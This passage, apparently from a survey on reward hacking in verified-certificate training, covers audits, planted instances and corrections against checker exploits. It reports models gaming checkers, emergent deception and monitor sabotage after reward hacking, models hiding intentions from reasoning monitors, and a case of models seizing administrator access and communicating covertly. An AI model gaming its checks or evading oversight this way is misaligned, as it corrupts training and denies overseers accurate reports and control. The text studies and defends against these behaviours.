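*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a small audit of actual certificates. Its models write counterexamples, which certify that a theorem is false, and each theorem has its own program to check them. One of the researchers judged 177 outputs by hand. The programs had accepted 101, of which 99 were valid, and rejected 76, of which 74 were invalid. The researchers found no sign of exploits. With two errors in 101, the true rate of false accepts could be between about 0.2 and 7 percent.

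### Planted instances

A *planted instance* is a training instance already known to have no valid certificate. If the checker accepts any output for it, there is a fault, and detecting it doesn't require a stronger checker. Moya and colleagues' impossibility result doesn't apply here, because the accepted output can't be right.

Planted instances are easy to make for most certificates:

- **Divisors.** Demand a certificate for a wrong answer, such as integers $u$ and $v$ with $240u + 46v = 3$. The left side is always even.
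- **Satisfiability.** Use a formula that a conventional solver has proved unsatisfiable, with the variables renamed and the clauses shuffled.
- **Lean.** Ask for a proof of the negation of a theorem that already has a proof.
- **Dafny.** Write a contract that requires the result to be both larger and smaller than the input.

With a pass-or-fail reward and a working checker, the only downside of planted instances is the computing time they use. If an attempt passes, the program has to discard the attempt's group instead of rewarding it. The program could also penalise the attempt, but the model might then learn to recognise planted instances and keep using the exploit elsewhere. Some planted instances should therefore be used only for measurement.

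It takes 2,995 attempts at planted instances to have a 95 percent chance of catching an exploit that appears in 0.1 percent of attempts. Random re-checking needs about as many attempts. If 10 percent of attempts genuinely succeed, it takes roughly 2,960 attempts to produce the 299 accepted outputs that need re-checking. Training has already produced those outputs, whereas planted instances require extra attempts. But planted instances don't need a stronger checker, which makes them much cheaper when that checker would be a person.

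Planted instances test the checker and the software around it. They don't reveal an exploit of a single weak statement, like the contract that accepted zero cowbells, because that exploit never appears on a planted instance with a different statement. Weak statements need re-checks or the screening described earlier.

### Length, similarity and held-out instances

Some statistics can help detect exploits without labeled outputs. A sharp drop in average output length may mean that the model has found a short exploit, and a rise may mean padding. Many near-identical certificates for different instances are also suspicious. With the faulty divisor checker that skips the divisibility test, the exploit always ends in $u = 0$, $v = 1$, which is correct only when the second number divides the first. If 40 percent of accepted outputs contained this pair, someone should inspect them.

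These statistics come from the training record, so they can't prove anything on their own, and an exploit may leave them unchanged. In Arunkumar and colleagues' runs, the number of named features rose early in training but the word counts stayed unremarkable, so an alarm based on length would have missed the padding. Such statistics are better used to pick outputs for a person to read, in addition to the random sample.

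Held-out instances, which training never uses, detect memorised answers. They don't detect exploits if only the training checker scores them, because an exploit that works on every training instance works on new ones too. In the toy model, the exploit would generalise better than genuine skill. The audit therefore needs to score a fixed set of held-out instances with both the training checker and the strongest available checker, and measure the gap between their acceptance rates. The renaming test measured the same gap.

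### Correcting the update with audited labels

Audits can also change what the model learns. Moya and colleagues do this with *projected audit correction*:

1. Estimate the gradient of the acceptance rate from the checker's verdicts.
2. Audit a random fraction of the accepted outputs, and from the exploits found, estimate the gradient of the probability of writing an exploit. Each exploit counts in inverse proportion to the audit rate.
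3. Remove the part of the exploit gradient that points along the acceptance gradient.
4. Take the usual GRPO step, and then a step against what remains of the exploit gradient.

Because of step 3, the correction leaves the acceptance rate unchanged to first order. If the checker accepts every correct output, genuine certificates must therefore replace any exploits the correction removes. The guarantee holds only if the audits cover all exploits throughout training and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the pressure towards exploits.

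They tested it on a language model with half a billion parameters. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, giving twelve digits, but the checker checked only the last two. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last pair and wrong earlier digits, so the model could exploit the checker by copying the hint. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct, copied and wrong answers, and then ran GRPO for 20 rounds. The table gives percentages of outputs on test prompts, averaged over five runs.

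| Training | Accepted | Correct | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| GRPO | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| Projected correction, all accepted outputs audited | 98.9 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 95.2 | 4.4 |
| Correction without step 3, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 96.1 | 3.4 |

The projection in step 3 made correctness rise sooner, but the simpler version ended up just as good. Auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs took about 72 audits per run, while auditing all of them took about 293.

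This is good evidence that a few labels can reverse the spread of an exploit that is already common. More than half of the accepted outputs were exploits at the start, so nearly every batch of audits contained some. If only 1 percent had been exploits, 72 audits would have included none about half the time.

### Choosing which outputs to audit

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler correction, which changes the reward of each exploit an audit catches. Suppose a group of 16 attempts contains four exploits with a reward of 1 and twelve failures with a reward of 0. Each exploit has an advantage of 1.73. Setting the exploits' rewards to 0 makes all 16 rewards equal, so the group produces no update. Setting them to −1 instead reverses the sign of every advantage, so training discourages the exploits as strongly as it would have reinforced them.

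When a stronger checker is too slow to run on every output, auditing the groups with the fewest passes first removes the most pressure toward exploits per audit. An exploit that is the only pass in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 if it is one of eight passes.

One study trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems, starting from a checkpoint at which 24 percent of its attempts were exploits, and audited a third of the passing outputs. When caught exploits were penalized and the groups with the fewest passes were audited first, exploits fell to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. With the same penalty and audit budget but randomly chosen groups, exploits made up 36 to 52 percent of attempts late in training, and the audits used about twice as many labels. Giving caught exploits the same reward as ordinary failures did not work reliably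 either, even when the groups with the fewest passes were audited first.

Random audits are still necessary to estimate the hacked share of the whole run, because a sample that favours groups with few passes gives a poor estimate of it. Someone with a limited budget could use a few hundred random audits to check for a problem, then switch to targeted audits if they find one.

### Noisy and one-sided verdicts

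When a checker makes random errors at known rates, the reward can be corrected. Cai and colleagues replace the checker's reward $\tilde R$ by

$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1},$$

where $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ are again the rates of false accepts and false rejects. On average this equals the true reward. The denominator is the share of the learning signal that survives the errors, as *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the subject, points out, so two rates of 20 percent leave 60 percent of it.

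The correction does not protect against exploits. If $\rho_0$ is 1 percent and $\rho_1$ is 10 percent, every accepted output gets 1.11 and every rejected one gets −0.01. An exploit passes every time, so it always gets 1.11, the same reward as an accepted genuine certificate. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real errors can depend on the output's content, and they treat their rates as averages in that case.

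Other checkers are reliable in only one direction. Public unit tests, for example, can prove that a program is wrong but not that it is right. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model before training. Depending on the benchmark, between 21 and 73 percent of the outputs that passed such partial checks were wrong, while every output that failed was wrong.

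Their method directly updates the model only on rejected outputs. It lowers the probability of each one, scaling the update by the fraction of the group that passed. The update weakens once the output is less probable than it was under a reference model. Averaged over five benchmarks, the share of problems solved within 16 attempts rose from 46.9 to 52.9 percent, compared with 48.9 percent for GRPO.

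This reduces the pressure towards exploits less than the name suggests. Probabilities add up to one, so pushing rejected outputs down raises the accepted ones as a whole, including any exploits among them. At the start of training, before the fading begins, the average update for an instance with acceptance rate $p$ and groups of $G$ attempts is the gradient of $p$ multiplied by $p(G-1)/G$. This points in the same direction as the ordinary policy gradient but has an extra factor of $p$. An instance that passes 0.1 percent of the time therefore counts a hundredth as much as one that passes 10 percent of the time, whereas GRPO gives rare passes extra weight. Hard instances have the highest hacked share, so giving them less weight probably explains part of the benefit, but it also slows learning on the instances where genuine certificates are scarce.

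A sound certificate checker with a strict time limit may reject valid certificates, but its acceptances are reliable. Amit and colleagues' original algorithm suits this case because it updates the model only on acceptances.

### Does exploiting spread to other behaviour?

More worryingly, a model that learns to cheat a checker may also start to misbehave elsewhere. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) examines this possibility. According to Rogero's review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), learning to exploit rewards drastically increased other unintended behaviour, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

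An earlier paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), found milder effects in a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking. The model gave no misaligned answers on the paper's main test, but an internal feature that the researchers associate with a toxic persona was more active than in a comparison model. The two studies trained their models differently and used different tests, so their results don't directly conflict. The later study found misalignment mainly in complex tasks, which a test of simple questions could miss.

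The most successful remedy in Anthropic's study was *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt tells the model that exploiting the reward is allowed. A model that exploits it is then following instructions, and developers still learn where their checker is weak. Nobody understands well why this works. Rogero notes that the method has gaps, citing April 2026 work by Dubiński and colleagues on how common interventions can hide the misbehaviour so that it appears only with particular triggers. He adds that the Anthropic researchers recommend inoculation prompting only as one safeguard among several.

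Training against a monitor that reads the model's reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions while it continues to exploit the reward. An exact check on the output, such as a list of the axioms a proof uses, reduces the incentive to hide them because the verdict doesn't depend on the reasoning.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to certificates. Amit and colleagues' small divisor model was trained from scratch on number pairs, so it has no other behaviour for an exploit to corrupt. A large language model that learns to slip placeholders into Lean proofs is closer to the models in these studies, but none of the studies tested proofs.

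### Recovering from an exploit

When an audit finds an exploit, the people running the training can recover in five steps:

1. Stop the run, and keep its logs and checkpoints.
2. Repair the checker or the statement. Add the exploit to the set of outputs that must fail, and run that set after every later change.
3. Re-score all saved accepted outputs with the repaired checker, and plot the hacked share over time.
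4. Return to a checkpoint from before the exploit started to spread, and resume from there.
5. Remove the exploits from everything else that stored accepted outputs, such as data for expert iteration, a conjecturer's training set, and the pass counts that set the difficulty of a curriculum.

Step 3 matters because the exploit almost always begins before anyone notices it. In the toy run, the exploit was already many times more common at the last checkpoint before the sudden jump than at the start, so returning to that checkpoint would not remove it.

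Repairing the checker and continuing from the latest checkpoint keeps the earlier training, but a model that mostly writes exploits will mostly fail the repaired checker. Moya and colleagues' model was correct 30.5 percent of the time before GRPO and 2.2 percent afterwards. If all prompts were equally hard, 95 percent of groups of eight would contain both passes and failures before GRPO, and only 16 percent would afterwards. Training from the later checkpoint would waste most attempts, because GRPO gets no signal from a group whose rewards are all the same. Li and colleagues did recover without returning to an earlier checkpoint, but their exploits made up only about a quarter of attempts, and they used a penalty that discourages exploits even when a group contains no genuine pass.

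Returning to an earlier checkpoint may also remove habits that a repair leaves in place. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for over two months, first to pass messages to one another and then to gain administrator control. OpenAI discovered this in early July 2026, revoked the access, patched the faults and continued training. Days later the models found a new way to communicate through the same system. This shows that a patch alone may not stop the behavior. It doesn't prove that an earlier checkpoint would have behaved better, since any capable model might have exploited the same opportunity.

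Researchers should also re-score published results, which is possible only if someone saved the outputs. A certificate takes little space, and a better checker can test it again years later. If a run logged only rewards, nobody can find out how many of its successes were real.
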